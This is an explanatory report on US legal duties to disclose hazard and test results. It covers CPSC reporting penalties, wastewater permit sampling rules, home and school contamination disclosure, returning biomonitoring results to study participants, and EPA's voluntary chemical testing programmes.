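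CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026) shows how a company and its regulator can disagree about when the company first knew of a hazard. In early 2019, Clorox microbiologists found bacteria in storage tanks and in finished bottles of Pine-Sol, a household cleaner. Their report called the bacteria "possibly a Pseudomonad". One bacterium in that group, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, can cause serious infections in people with weakened immune systems. Clorox told CPSC in September 2022 and recalled the products the following month.

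CPSC staff charged that Clorox had enough information before then to be required to report. Clorox replied that it had reported promptly once it identified *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Clorox agreed to pay $14.15 million without admitting a violation. If companies had to report only after identifying the species, they could delay reporting by delaying the test. The settlement addresses this by requiring Clorox to set rules for when a contaminated sample must undergo species-specific testing.

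Fixing the product does not remove the duty to report. According to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), Johnson received at least 874 reports of treadmills that changed speed, stopped or accelerated unexpectedly, including at least 71 reports of injuries. It changed production twice but did not report the problem immediately.

Both penalties were near the legal limit. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) capped fines at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The U.S. Code requires new limits every five years, and the latest were due by 1 December 2026. Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026) would remove the limit for a related series. CPSC commissioners have called that limit too low to hold multi-billion-dollar companies accountable.

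Prosecutors can bring criminal charges when a company deceives the regulator. Royal Sovereign told CPSC in 2010 that it knew of two fires involving its air conditioners, but it knew of at least 16. The company agreed to a civil penalty of about $16 million, and in April 2026 a court fined it another $8 million, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

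CPSC depends on these reports because it is small. Its 2026 budget request covered 459 staff to oversee thousands of types of product, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. But customers often do not see the reports, because CPSC generally cannot publish one unless the company consents or the agency files a complaint, reaches a settlement, or makes a public health or safety finding. European Union law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous to inform consumers as well as the authorities.

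### Extra samples of water

American factories and sewage works need permits to discharge waste into rivers, lakes and the sea. A permit usually sets limits for particular pollutants and a schedule for measuring them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions applicable to all permits*, an operator that uses an approved method to measure a pollutant more often than its permit requires must include the extra results in its regular report.

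This rule applies to good and bad results alike, so an operator cannot choose which ones to report. Suppose a permit requires one sample a month and limits the monthly average to 10 milligrams per litre. An operator takes four samples, which measure 8, 9, 12 and 15. Reporting only the 8 would make it appear to comply, but the rule requires it to report the average of all four, which is 11 and exceeds the limit.

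Extra sampling is therefore risky for an operator whose one required sample would have passed. It can also bring an operator into compliance. If the required sample measures 12 and three extra samples each measure 8, the average falls to 9 and the operator complies. Which effect is larger depends on how clean the discharge usually is, so the rule mainly discourages extra sampling by operators that expect to find a problem.

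Operators can still run some tests without adding them to the report. EPA's *NPDES Reporting Requirements Handbook* (2013) limits the duty to samples from the locations named in the permit, and EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) repeats that the duty covers only tests done with approved methods. For example, an engineer can trace a fault with a quick test kit or by sampling a pipe inside the plant. But the permitting authority can demand any information it needs to check compliance. If a breach may endanger health or the environment, the operator must report it orally within 24 hours and usually in writing within five days.

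The permit rule can miss newly recognised hazards because it requires companies to report extra measurements only if they were made with an approved method. EPA had no approved method for measuring PFOA in wastewater during the decades when DuPont was sampling for it, so the rule would not have required DuPont to report extra PFOA measurements.

The drinking-water rule covers fewer tests. Water utilities regularly send customers a report on water quality. Under 40 CFR 141.153, the report must give and explain the results of any monitoring that indicates *Cryptosporidium* in the source or treated water, or radon in the treated water. For other contaminants found through additional monitoring, EPA only "strongly encourages" utilities to report results that may indicate a health concern. A utility that voluntarily tests for an unregulated chemical can therefore lawfully leave the result out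 of its report.

### Results about people's homes

A family that agrees to have its home tested can take on the same kinds of duty. Under the federal lead-paint law of 1992, a seller or landlord of a home built before 1978 must attach a lead warning to the contract, disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any reports on it. The law gives a buyer 10 days to arrange an inspection, unless the two sides agree otherwise, but it doesn't require a test.

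Goho (2016), in *The Legal Implications of Report Back in Household Exposure Studies*, examined how disclosure duties affect people who let scientists test the air or dust in their homes. Most laws on lead in housing refer to paint, not dust. But high lead levels in an old house's dust suggest that the paint contains lead, and Goho concludes that the owner would then have to disclose it. Some states also require owners to remove or cover the paint.

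State rules on home sales add further duties. When Goho wrote, 36 states required sellers to fill in a disclosure form, and almost all of those forms covered lead and asbestos. Seven states also made sellers disclose whether anyone had tested the property for hazardous substances, even if the result was good.

Disclosure forms in three states, Indiana, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, listed PCBs, industrial chemicals that the United States banned in 1979, but set no minimum concentration. Read literally, the forms would make a seller disclose any trace, although one study found PCBs in 31% of 120 homes on Cape Cod in Massachusetts. Goho thinks it more reasonable to treat only high levels as a hazard.

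Many forms also ask about "environmental hazards" in general. Goho interprets that phrase from the examples listed with it, such as asbestos and lead paint. These are part of the building, well known to be harmful and, in most cases, heavily regulated. On that reading, sellers would probably not have to disclose phthalates, which are common in plastics, though that could change as the evidence grows. Chlordane was a common termite treatment until the 1980s, and by the early 1990s residents of treated homes were suing over it.

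Federal hazardous-waste laws rarely apply to household tests, because they exempt household waste or set thresholds far above what a home would contain. Goho concludes that most results create no legal duty, and those that do usually concern something the family would want to know for its own safety. He recommends that scientists still offer people their results, but explain the legal risk before the study begins. Participants worried about the risk can decline to see their results.

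New York has rules for both owners and tenants. Vapours from polluted soil or groundwater, including solvents left by dry cleaners and factories, can seep into buildings. Families near a contaminated site in Ithaca waited 10 to 12 weeks for the results of tests in their homes. The state then passed a law giving its environment department 30 days to send certain test results to property owners, according to the Lansing Star, a local news site.

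A separate law, in force since December 2008, requires owners to tell their tenants about indoor air contamination. The Habitat Group's *Notify Tenants of Air Contamination Report Results* (2008) explains that an owner who receives a report of contamination above government guidelines has 15 days to give tenants fact sheets and notice of any public meetings. Tenants can ask for the full report. New leases must mention the tests in bold type on the first page.

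This duty applies only to reports from companies or others cleaning up a polluted site under a state programme. A landlord who privately hires a consultant to test the air does not have this duty, so the law gives landlords little reason to avoid doing their own tests.

### Duties under tort law

Even where no statute applies, American courts can order an organisation to compensate people it failed to warn. A seller or landlord must disclose serious hidden defects, and a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about. In principle, a manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by refusing to run an obvious test, but Wagner argued that in practice injured people often cannot prove what the missing test would have shown.

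Property owners must sometimes warn visitors too. Goho thinks a homeowner would rarely be liable for chemicals in household air or dust, because a short visit seldom causes harm. People who work in a building all day have stronger claims. Employees at EPA headquarters developed neurological illnesses after a renovation in the late 1980s and won damages from the building's owner.

American courts commonly hold that someone who undertakes a service to protect others must perform it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to provide it. The volunteer is liable if carelessness increased the danger or if people were harmed because they relied on the service. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had volunteered to inspect a building site, where a hoist later fell with workers aboard.

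A voluntary testing programme could create the same kind of duty. If a landlord promised to test tenants' water and warn them of any lead, tenants might stop buying bottled water. A landlord who then found lead and said nothing would be in a weaker legal position than one who had never offered to test. The doctrine gives cautious organisations a reason not to volunteer, but they can limit their liability by stating clearly what they will test and reporting what they find.

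*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a 2001 Maryland case, concerned researchers who had lead test results for children's homes. The institute, a Baltimore research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted to find cheaper ways to reduce lead in old rental housing. Its EPA-funded study compared houses with different degrees of repair by measuring lead in their dust and in the blood of the young children who lived there.

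Researchers took dust samples from Ericka Grimes's home in March 1993 and found places with high lead levels. They did not tell her mother until December. In the meantime, the lead in Ericka's blood rose from 9 micrograms per decilitre in April to 32 in September.

The trial court ruled for the institute because it found no legal duty to warn the family. Maryland's highest court reversed. It held that a consent form can be a contract, and that a duty of care normally arises from the relationship between researchers and their subjects and can also arise from federal rules on human research. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the institute had broken its duty.

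The court also wrote that parents could not consent to research that put a child at risk and offered the child no medical benefit, and later explained that "at risk" meant more than a minimal risk. The study's defenders argued that most cheap housing in Baltimore contained untreated lead paint, so the children might have been worse off elsewhere. That is a serious reason to run the study, but it does not justify waiting nine months to tell a family about lead in its home.

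*Grimes* binds only Maryland's courts. Goho nevertheless thinks that researchers elsewhere may have a duty to warn participants of a significant health risk.

### PCBs in schools, and whether owners avoid testing

Until the 1970s, builders sealed joints around windows and walls with flexible caulk that contained PCBs. Robert Herrick of Harvard and his colleagues sampled caulk from 24 buildings around Boston, including schools, and found more than 50 parts per million of PCBs in eight of them. Goho explains that EPA considers the continued use of such caulk illegal. Removing it from a large school can cost millions of dollars, partly because PCBs soak into the surrounding brick and concrete.

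Material above the limit is illegal whether or not anyone has tested it, so a school that has never sampled its caulk may be breaking the law without knowing it. Sampling shows the school whether it is, and gives parents evidence they could use in court.

An air test does not have the same effect, because it does not show which material the PCBs came from or how concentrated they are there. It does show roughly what pupils and teachers are breathing, which matters more for their health, so a school can learn about exposure without establishing that it is breaking the law. EPA has generally advised schools to improve ventilation and cleaning and to test the air, and has treated caulk sampling as a later step.

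EPA seems aware that strict enforcement could do harm. It has said that enforcement "may not be the most effective tool to reduce health risks" from PCBs in schools, and that such buildings will usually be a low priority. But private citizens can also enforce the law.

In Malibu, California, a school district found illegal caulk in some rooms and removed it, but declined to sample similar caulk elsewhere. EPA did not insist on more sampling. Campaigners obtained their own samples, some far above the limit, and sued. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the district to remove the illegal material by the end of 2019. EPA's lenient policy did not protect the district, so other schools still have a reason to leave their caulk untested.

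Homeowners also sometimes refuse tests. The Habitat Group reported that some residents of Greenpoint, Brooklyn, kept state inspectors out because they feared that a finding of toxic vapour would lower the value of their homes or lead officials to condemn them. This is direct evidence that owners avoid testing, but not that disclosure laws are the cause, because the residents feared the contamination becoming known, which could hurt them even without a duty to report it.

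Many owners would not test even if they could keep the result private. Bernstein (1994), in *Radon in Rental Housing*, found that the threat of lawsuits had little influence on whether landlords tested for radon. Tenants breathe the gas, but the landlord controls the building and would pay for repairs. Bernstein therefore recommended that states require landlords to disclose and reduce high radon levels, and require tests when rental buildings are sold, since the buyer and seller can then negotiate who pays.

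None of this evidence measures how many tests disclosure mandates prevent. The mandates probably deter testing most where, as with PCBs in caulk, the test has little use except to reveal an expensive legal obligation. They probably deter it less where the organisation needs the result for its own purposes, as DuPont did to manage its workers' exposure and Clorox did to control product quality.

Vermont dealt with the problem by making testing mandatory. In 2020 its largest city, Burlington, closed its high school after finding PCBs while preparing for a renovation, and pupils later attended classes in a former department store. The following year, the legislature ordered indoor air tests for PCBs in every school built or renovated before 1980 and provided state money for them.

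## Telling residents, workers and study participants what was found

In 1999, researchers from the Silent Spring Institute in Massachusetts collected air, dust and urine samples from women on Cape Cod and tested them for 89 chemicals that can interfere with hormones. The women soon began phoning to ask what the researchers had found and whether the levels were safe. Nobody had measured some of these chemicals in homes before, so the researchers could not say which levels were typical, let alone which were harmful.

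Scientists at the time usually reported an individual result only if a doctor could act on it, such as a high blood lead level. The Cape Cod team instead let each woman choose whether to see her own results (Brody, Dunagan and colleagues, 2014, *Reporting individual results for biomonitoring and environmental exposures*). Reporting results to individuals has since become more common. Under a 2006 law, participants in California's biomonitoring programme, which measures chemicals in people's bodies, are entitled to their complete results on request. In a later European pilot study, most of the countries involved sent results by post to participating mothers who had not declined them.

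### How report-back works

Brody and colleagues recommend that a report answer five questions: what the researchers found, how much of it, where it came from, whether it is safe and what the recipient should do. The researchers must also decide who gets a report, and when.

Many studies ask people whether they want their results when they sign the consent form, and nearly everyone says yes. In a Flemish study of chemicals in umbilical cord blood, 91.8% did, according to *Participant Experiences in a Human Biomonitoring Study*. Making people phone for their results works less well. One scientist interviewed for *Toxic ignorance and right-to-know in biomonitoring results communication* (Morello-Frosch, Brody and colleagues, 2009) said that, of the participants who had not called, a third later expressed interest in their results.

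Participants want to hear the results quickly, and before they read about them in a newspaper, but researchers prefer to wait for peer review. Researchers studying people exposed to PFOA in drinking water along the Ohio River reported their results after peer review but before publication, in a timed sequence of messages to participants, doctors, the press and the community. Waiting for review makes less sense when a result is urgent, as with the lead dust in *Grimes*.

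The result must also be reliable. US rules bar laboratories without clinical certification from reporting individual results, yet medical privacy law sometimes entitles participants to them. The National Academies report *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018) recommends letting ethics boards approve the return of results from uncertified laboratories if the analysis is sound, the value to participants outweighs the risks, and participants are told the limits of the result. Researchers would still need a certified laboratory for any result meant to guide medical treatment.

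Brody and colleagues recommend reporting both individual and aggregate results. People can learn about their own exposure from individual results, while aggregate results can show that a whole neighbourhood has a problem and reach people who were never tested. Preparing individual reports can also draw attention to cases that an average hides. Two Cape Cod homes had exceptionally high PCB levels in their dust. Because the researchers knew they would have to talk to the residents, they retested the dust, took blood samples and inspected the homes. They concluded that a wood floor finish was the likely source, and that it was a neglected source of PCBs in older homes generally.

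A report needs a benchmark to show whether a person's level of a chemical is high. Many chemicals have no health guideline, so researchers compare a person's level with those of other participants or with the national median. These comparisons can mislead people about safety. Suppose the highest safe level of a chemical is 10, though nobody knows this yet, and the median in a polluted town is 30. A resident with a level of 20 is below the median but has twice the safe level. In a cleaner town with a median of 2, a resident with a level of 6 has three times the median but is safe. When no guideline exists, the report has to say so and explain that the comparison shows only how a person's level compares with other people's, not whether it is safe.

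A single sample may not represent someone's usual exposure, and the evidence that a chemical causes harm may come mainly from animals. Reports can still include practical steps for reducing exposure, such as declining paper receipts or washing hands more often. If only a policy change would reduce the exposure, Brody and colleagues advise saying so.

### What recipients understand and do

Most people can read a well-designed graph of their results. *A personalized tutorial to improve understanding of individual chemical results* (Boronow, Maruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with participants in two pregnancy studies, in Illinois and San Francisco. A smartphone tutorial showed participants their own chemical level among everyone else's and asked four questions, such as how their level compared with the US median. It gave a hint after each wrong answer and let them try again.

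Of the 270 people who answered all four questions, 70% got them all right on the first try and 96% within two. The gap between people with and without a bachelor's degree shrank from 34 percentage points to 11. However, only 16% of those who opened the tutorial had no degree, and the questions tested whether people could read a graph, not judge a risk.

People often want a judgement about risk that researchers cannot give. *Integrating participant feedback and concerns* (Samon, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes focus groups in Houston that reviewed draft reports on chemicals collected by wristbands. The drafts said several times that there was no safe level to compare the results with, but seven participants asked for one anyway. One regretted that the researchers couldn't "give us a bottom line". All the participants still wanted their results.

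It is less clear whether people act on what they learn. Boronow and colleagues suggested ways to reduce exposure and analysed responses to 16 of them. For 14 of the 16, at least three quarters of the people who were not already following the suggestion said they wanted to, but nobody checked whether they did. The Flemish participants had received a table by post comparing their levels with those of other participants but not with any health guideline. Most of the 11 who were interviewed said the results had not led them to act.

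*A Personalized Intervention to Increase Environmental Health Literacy and Readiness to Change*, a study in northern Nevada, gave participants their urine results along with personal advice. The share who said that not knowing what to do made it hard to reduce their exposure fell from 79% before report-back to 35% afterwards. *Reducing Exposures to Endocrine Disruptors (REED) study* reports that levels of one phthalate also fell among the 55 people who took a second urine test. But 424 people answered the first survey and only 174 answered the second, and there was no control group. The people who stayed were probably the most motivated, so the figures may overstate the effect.

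Randomised comparisons give better evidence. Brody, Cirillo and colleagues (2021), in *Outcomes from Returning Individual versus Only Study-Wide Biomonitoring Results*, randomly assigned 295 women to receive either their own results or only the study's overall findings. Black participants engaged more with reports that contained their own results. Boronow, Cohn and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Individual or Study-Wide Report-Back on Knowledge*, found similar changes in behaviour after both kinds of report. General advice about the sources of chemicals in everyday products may therefore matter more than a personal measurement. That may not hold for people with unusual exposures, like the residents of the two Cape Cod homes.

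People can also use their results to act together. *Development of personal air pollution exposure report-back materials* describes people living near an oil refinery who could do little individually to reduce their exposure. They used their results in a campaign that led to a court decision limiting the refinery's expansion.

### Letters to exposed workers

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had to decide what to tell workers about past exposures, including exposures in jobs they had since left. *The Right to Know* (1977), a NIOSH report written for a Senate subcommittee, estimated that as many as 880,000 Americans worked with regulated carcinogens. Many employers did not know what their staff were handling. More than 70% of the exposures recorded in a NIOSH national survey came from trade-name products whose ingredients the company could not identify.

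NIOSH held that workers had a right to know about clearly hazardous exposures, but warned that notifying them by letter without counselling and medical care could do harm. Most health insurance did not cover the follow-up examinations. Workers might also avoid a check-up for fear of losing their jobs, since they had no general right to move to safer work at the same pay.

Since 1988, NIOSH has sent letters with its findings to the workers it studied. Unlike personal blood test results, the letters describe the risk to a group. For example, NIOSH may tell former workers at a plant that they have a higher risk of bladder cancer, but not which of them will get it.

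In *Workers' response to risk notification* (1995), Boal, Friedland and Schulte examined seven of these notifications, sent to 15,958 people. Between 0.3% and 3.8% of recipients telephoned, most often to ask about their risk of disease or to describe their health. Only 5% of callers wanted information on legal issues. In three of the notifications, workers could also return a postcard with comments and ratings, and between 8.8% and 17.6% did.

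About two thirds of respondents rated the materials as well done, while 15% had difficulty reading them. These figures probably make the letters look better than they were, because a worker who could not understand one was unlikely to reply. Boal and colleagues warned that the people who responded might not be representative. The figures also don't measure how many recipients went to a doctor, which is the main benefit a notice about cancer risk could bring.

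### Blood tests for PFAS

The Flemish government commissioned blood tests for people living within three kilometres of a chemical plant in Antwerp after investigators found high levels of PFOS in nearby soil and groundwater. PFOS is one of the PFAS, a large group of persistent industrial chemicals. In the summer of 2021, 796 residents took part, according to *Integrating human biomonitoring exposure data into a primary care morbidity database*.

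Unlike the earlier Flemish letters, the Antwerp reports used health benchmarks from a German expert commission. The commission expects no harm below the lower benchmark, but considers harm possible above the higher one and advises people at that level to reduce their exposure. Participants' levels exceeded both normal background levels and the health benchmarks, so comparing participants only with their neighbours would have falsely reassured them. In the San Francisco pregnancy study, by contrast, participants who received PFAS results saw them alongside other participants' levels and the US median.

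Even with a clear benchmark, people have few remedies. They can change their water supply, but some PFAS stay in the body for years. *Health and Psychological Concerns of Communities Affected by Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances* describes residents of a contaminated part of Veneto, in northern Italy, who felt personally violated when they learned how much PFAS was in their blood.

Poor communication can also cause distress. *Per and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Tap Water Following an Accidental Release* reports lasting unease among residents of McKeesport, Pennsylvania, after firefighting foam entered the water system. Residents said that local authorities had not clearly explained the long-term health risks, and they felt excluded from decisions. Neither study compared people who received results with similar people who did not, so they cannot show whether telling people causes more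 distress than it prevents.

### Homes in Lower Manhattan and taps in schools

After the World Trade Center collapsed in September 2001, EPA offered residents of Lower Manhattan free cleaning and asbestos tests. EPA's *WTC Residential Testing Results* explains that residents received the results for their own homes by mail within four to six weeks. The public could see only totals and the blocks where homes had passed or failed, so residents could not learn whether the apartment next door had asbestos.

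EPA set the limit at 0.0009 asbestos fibres per cubic centimetre of air and explained that if 10,000 people breathed that level for 30 years, there might be one extra case of cancer. Sometimes so much dust collected on a filter that technicians could not count the fibres. EPA listed these homes as "Not Determined" and recommended cleaning and retesting any that had been tested but not cleaned.

The results of a second voluntary programme, in 2007 and 2008, look different depending on whether one counts samples or buildings. EPA's *Lower Manhattan Test and Clean Program* covers 11,199 air and dust samples, of which 184, or 1.6%, exceeded the programme's benchmarks. The 184 samples came from 17 of the 183 apartments and from the common areas of 16 of the 21 buildings. The programme could therefore truthfully report either that fewer than 2% of samples were high or that three quarters of the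 buildings had a high reading in a shared area.

Lead in dust accounted for 174 of the high samples and came mostly from sources inside the buildings. EPA cautioned that the owners and residents had volunteered, so the figures did not describe Lower Manhattan as a whole.

Some school districts that tested their water voluntarily told the public much less. In March 2016, Matt Genna, a consultant who sampled school water in New Jersey, wrote that schools there tested for lead every year without being required to, but typically did not release the results. Newark had just published readings of 16 to 558 parts per billion. EPA's action level is 15, so the range probably leaves out the taps that passed. Genna noted that nobody knew how long children and staff had been drinking the contaminated water.

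In Portland, Oregon, the school district tested water at two schools in March 2016 but did not tell parents about high lead readings until late May. It then shut off drinking fountains throughout the district for the rest of the school year.

EPA had a reason to keep each Manhattan apartment's results private, because they concerned someone's home. A school has no similar reason to withhold a drinking fountain's reading, and parents who know the result can immediately start sending their children to school with bottled water.

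### Objections to report-back

Ethics boards long discouraged researchers from reporting individual results because they worried that bad news would frighten people who could do nothing about it. In one survey that the National Academies committee reviewed, more than 10% of respondents agreed that they would seriously consider suicide if a test showed a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease. But when researchers gave such results to relatives of Alzheimer's patients, those with the risk gene had a temporary rise in distress about the test and were not significantly more anxious or depressed than people who had not received their results.

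The evidence on chemicals is similar. In their 2021 trial, Brody and colleagues found only a small increase in worry. Earlier interviews by Silent Spring and its collaborators also found little undue alarm, but the interviewers favoured giving people their results and had prepared the reports carefully. The National Academies committee stressed that there was too little research to rule out harm. It cited a study in which people with the Alzheimer's risk gene did worse on memory tests if they knew they carried it.

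A lack of remedies is a more serious problem for people with little money. *Reporting to parents on children's exposures to asthma triggers* (Perovich, Ohayon and colleagues, 2018) notes that ethics boards hesitated to approve reports for low-income communities, partly because families might be unable to reduce their exposure. Parents in public housing nevertheless responded positively to their children's results. But tenants may still be unable to replace the flooring, and health insurance does not pay for home repairs. Brody and colleagues' 2014 review does not settle how much researchers must help in such cases.

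Another objection is that people may misread an uncertain result. The National Academies committee found few actual cases of harm from inaccurate or misinterpreted research results, but cited a patient who had unnecessary preventive surgery after someone misinterpreted a clinical genetic test. Checking a result for laboratory errors matters more than waiting until scientists fully understand it, because people can reasonably choose to receive a result even if its meaning for their health is unclear, but they can't protect themselves against an error they don't know about. *Identifying Issues and Priorities in Reporting Back Environmental Health Data* describes a Canadian compromise in which researchers used a decision tree, based on health guidelines and normal ranges, to decide how to report each result.

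Report-back also takes money and staff time from research. Software can reduce the cost of preparing reports. *DERBI* (Boronow, Susmann and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that produces individual reports for large studies. The counselling or medical care that some results call for still needs separate funding. In 1977, NIOSH estimated that examining all workers then exposed to regulated carcinogens would cost about $230 million a year.

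The National Academies committee concluded that research ethics permits but does not generally require returning individual results to participants. The case for returning them is stronger when the results are more valuable to participants and easier to return. Researchers may withhold results if the consent form said they would, unless a reliable result suggests that someone is in imminent danger.

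Privacy is harder to protect when a result concerns property. A bad result can lower a home's value, as well as create the legal duties that Goho described. The University of Michigan Dioxin Exposure Study, which began in 2004, tested blood, household dust and soil for 29 dioxins and related chemicals. According to the National Academies, participants could choose whether to receive the results for each kind of sample, partly because knowing the soil levels could cost owners money. That choice protects the owner, but a tenant or a child who plays in the garden may also need the result.

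## Voluntary testing programmes for industrial chemicals

Many of the chemicals that researchers find in people's homes and blood have no health guideline, partly because nobody has published the toxicity tests needed to set one. In 1998, EPA began asking American chemical companies to fill such gaps voluntarily. Its High Production Volume Challenge covered chemicals that companies made or imported in large quantities. A smaller pilot, the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, covered chemicals that children might be exposed to.

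### Why EPA asked for volunteers

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it declared that companies should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals. But it did not make them test chemicals that were already on the market. To create a testing mandate for one of these, EPA had to write a formal rule, and it first had to find that:

- the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or companies produce it in substantial quantities and people or the environment may have substantial exposure to it;
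- existing information is not enough to judge its effects; and
- testing is necessary to fill the gap.

EPA could require testing by showing that a chemical might be dangerous, but this was hard to show without the test results. Denison (2007) called this a Catch-22 in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a report for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund. EPA could also require testing on the basis of large-scale exposure, but it often lacked exposure data too.

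*Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that a testing rule could take 2 to 10 years to complete. EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. EPA would have needed more than three centuries to cover the roughly 2,800 chemicals in the Challenge at that pace.

Industry representatives told the GAO that EPA's powers were adequate. They said EPA could first write a rule to collect companies' existing studies, then decide whether to require more. EPA officials replied that writing two rules in succession would be slow and expensive. Companies already had to report evidence of substantial risk, but they generally did not have to submit tests showing that a chemical was not toxic.

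The public therefore knew little about even the most common chemicals. EPA found in 1998 that 43% of high-volume chemicals had no public data on any of six main types of hazard, and only 7% had some data on all six.

### How the High Production Volume Challenge worked

EPA launched the Challenge in October 1998 with the Environmental Defense Fund and two trade associations. It covered chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least one million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. EPA encouraged companies to volunteer or face regulation, according to Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*. Each sponsor promised a standard set of basic data on a chemical's physical properties, its behaviour in the environment, and its toxicity to mammals and aquatic life. The main route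 had five steps:

1. A company or group of companies committed to sponsor a chemical.
2. The sponsor gathered existing studies and wrote detailed summaries of them.
3. It submitted the summaries with a test plan, which explained how it would fill any remaining gaps. EPA put both online.
4. EPA and the public had 120 days to comment. EPA asked sponsors not to start testing before then, and to answer its comments within 60 days.
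5. The sponsor carried out any tests and submitted a final data set. These were due by the end of 2004, and EPA was to publish all the data by the end of 2005.

A test plan did not have to include any tests, because sponsors could estimate a chemical's toxicity with a computer model or by "read-across", which means predicting it from test results for a similar chemical. Many sponsors also grouped related chemicals into categories so that a few tests could cover a whole category.

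Companies could also take part through an international programme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In that programme, governments reviewed the sponsors' draft assessments, but the public could not comment. By July 2007, sponsors had made a first submission for 97% of the chemicals on the main American route and 52% of those on the international one.

### What sponsors had delivered by 2007

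Denison counted where each of the 2,782 chemicals on the original list stood in July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline for final data:

| Status | Share of list |
|---|---|
| **Final data set** | 40% |
| **Test plan or draft assessment only** | 20% |
| **Neither of these yet** | 15% |
| **No sponsor** | 10% |
| **Exempt or removed** | 15% |

Most of the removed chemicals had fallen below the production threshold. Companies had sponsored 1,899, or 88%, of the chemicals that remained for industry. Only 51% of those 1,899 had final data sets. The 40% in the table is higher than these figures imply, probably because it includes chemicals that governments had sponsored.

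On the American route, calling a submission "final" meant only that its sponsor considered the data complete. EPA found gaps in at least two of the first five final submissions it assessed.

Other sources give different numbers of sponsored chemicals because they count different things. Companies sponsored 373 chemicals that were not on EPA's original list, which was based on 1990 production. Of these, 101 came from a 1994 list, and most of the others were lower-volume relatives of listed chemicals. Adding the 373 to the 1,899 gives 2,272, which is consistent with the figure of "over 2,200" in EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships*. Bishop and colleagues counted only the 1,420 chemicals with test plans on file at EPA in January 2010, which leaves out many in the international programme.

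Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data elements. They planned to fill 50–60% with existing experiments, more than half of them unpublished, and 30–40% with estimates. EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund or both said that more testing was or might be necessary for 83% of the submissions that either had reviewed. At least one of them disagreed with the sponsor's reasons for the grouping in nearly half of the proposals to group chemicals.

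Many sponsors revised their plans in response, but EPA could not require them to. Bishop and colleagues found that EPA recommended 154 additional animal tests and that sponsors declined 79 of them. Sponsors also ran 12 of the 49 tests that EPA had told them were unnecessary.

EPA had said it would require testing of chemicals that nobody sponsored. In December 2000 it proposed a rule for 37 of them. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17, and EPA later dropped one of those. By July 2007, test rules applied to 16 of the 265 unsponsored chemicals, or 6%.

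### Whether the Challenge succeeded

Denison gave industry an overall grade of D and EPA a C-minus, but he acknowledged that the Challenge was making basic hazard data public for more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier American effort. Sponsors had completed data sets for about 960 chemicals in nine years, while EPA had compelled tests on about 200 in three decades.

According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, argued that companies had always had the data to prove their chemicals safe and that the Challenge had already provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals. Denison's figures contradict the second claim. The first is partly right, since sponsors met about a third of the data requirements with unpublished studies. Bishop and colleagues also cite a finding that EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund had overlooked many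 databases when they first reported the gap.

Workers and residents cannot use a study that stays in a company's files. For chemicals with such studies, the Challenge mainly led companies to disclose old tests. It was less successful at producing new ones.

Whether that is a failure depends partly on how one views animal testing. Bishop and her colleagues, who worked for the animal rights group PETA, regarded the low rate of new testing as an achievement. They estimated that separate tests for every requirement would have used 3.5 million animals, compared with the 127,000 that sponsors used. Denison accepted that using estimates instead of tests could save animals and money, but thought sponsors relied on estimates too heavily.

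He also warned that a company could accept a computer estimate when it suggested a chemical was safe, and pay for a real test only when it suggested a hazard. He recommended that sponsors report the results of every method they use. Otherwise, reviewers cannot tell whether a company has chosen the method with the most favourable result.

Even a complete data set was enough only for an initial screening. It did not cover effects on hormones or on the developing brain, and sponsors did not have to report how people used a chemical or came into contact with it. The data were also hard to use, because EPA's public database, which opened in 2006, often listed several studies of the same effect in different units without indicating which was best. Industry abandoned its promise to track the programme's progress online, so the Environmental Defense Fund did it instead.

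EPA presented the Challenge as a partnership that would give the public access to information for environmental decisions, and it also used the data itself. In late 2006, it ran an automated screen on 755 chemicals and put 213 in the group most in need of further review, but could not classify 272. EPA later wrote hazard summaries to help it decide which chemicals to regulate first, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), which GAO updated with EPA's response to its recommendations.

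EPA had hoped that companies would routinely test chemicals as output grew. In 2005, trade associations announced a follow-up programme for 574 chemicals that had newly reached high production volumes. By July 2007, companies had sponsored 231 of them, and none of the resulting data was public.

EPA meanwhile continued to write rules for the unsponsored chemicals. In 2011, after three test rules, it proposed a plan for the last 45. Denison and Tracy explain in *No orphan left behind* that EPA had enough evidence of exposure to require tests on only 23. For the other 22, it proposed that companies notify it before any significant new use, so that it could reconsider testing if exposure was likely to rise. Denison and Tracy supported the plan but pointed out that some sponsored chemicals also still lacked basic data.

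### The children's programme

In December 2000, EPA announced a pilot to find out whether 23 chemicals posed a risk to children. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 industry groups had volunteered to sponsor 20 of them.

The pilot had three tiers of increasingly detailed study. At each tier, the sponsor reported on the chemical's toxicity, children's exposure and the resulting risk. A panel of outside experts discussed the report, and EPA then decided whether it needed the next tier. If it did, the sponsor could choose whether to continue.

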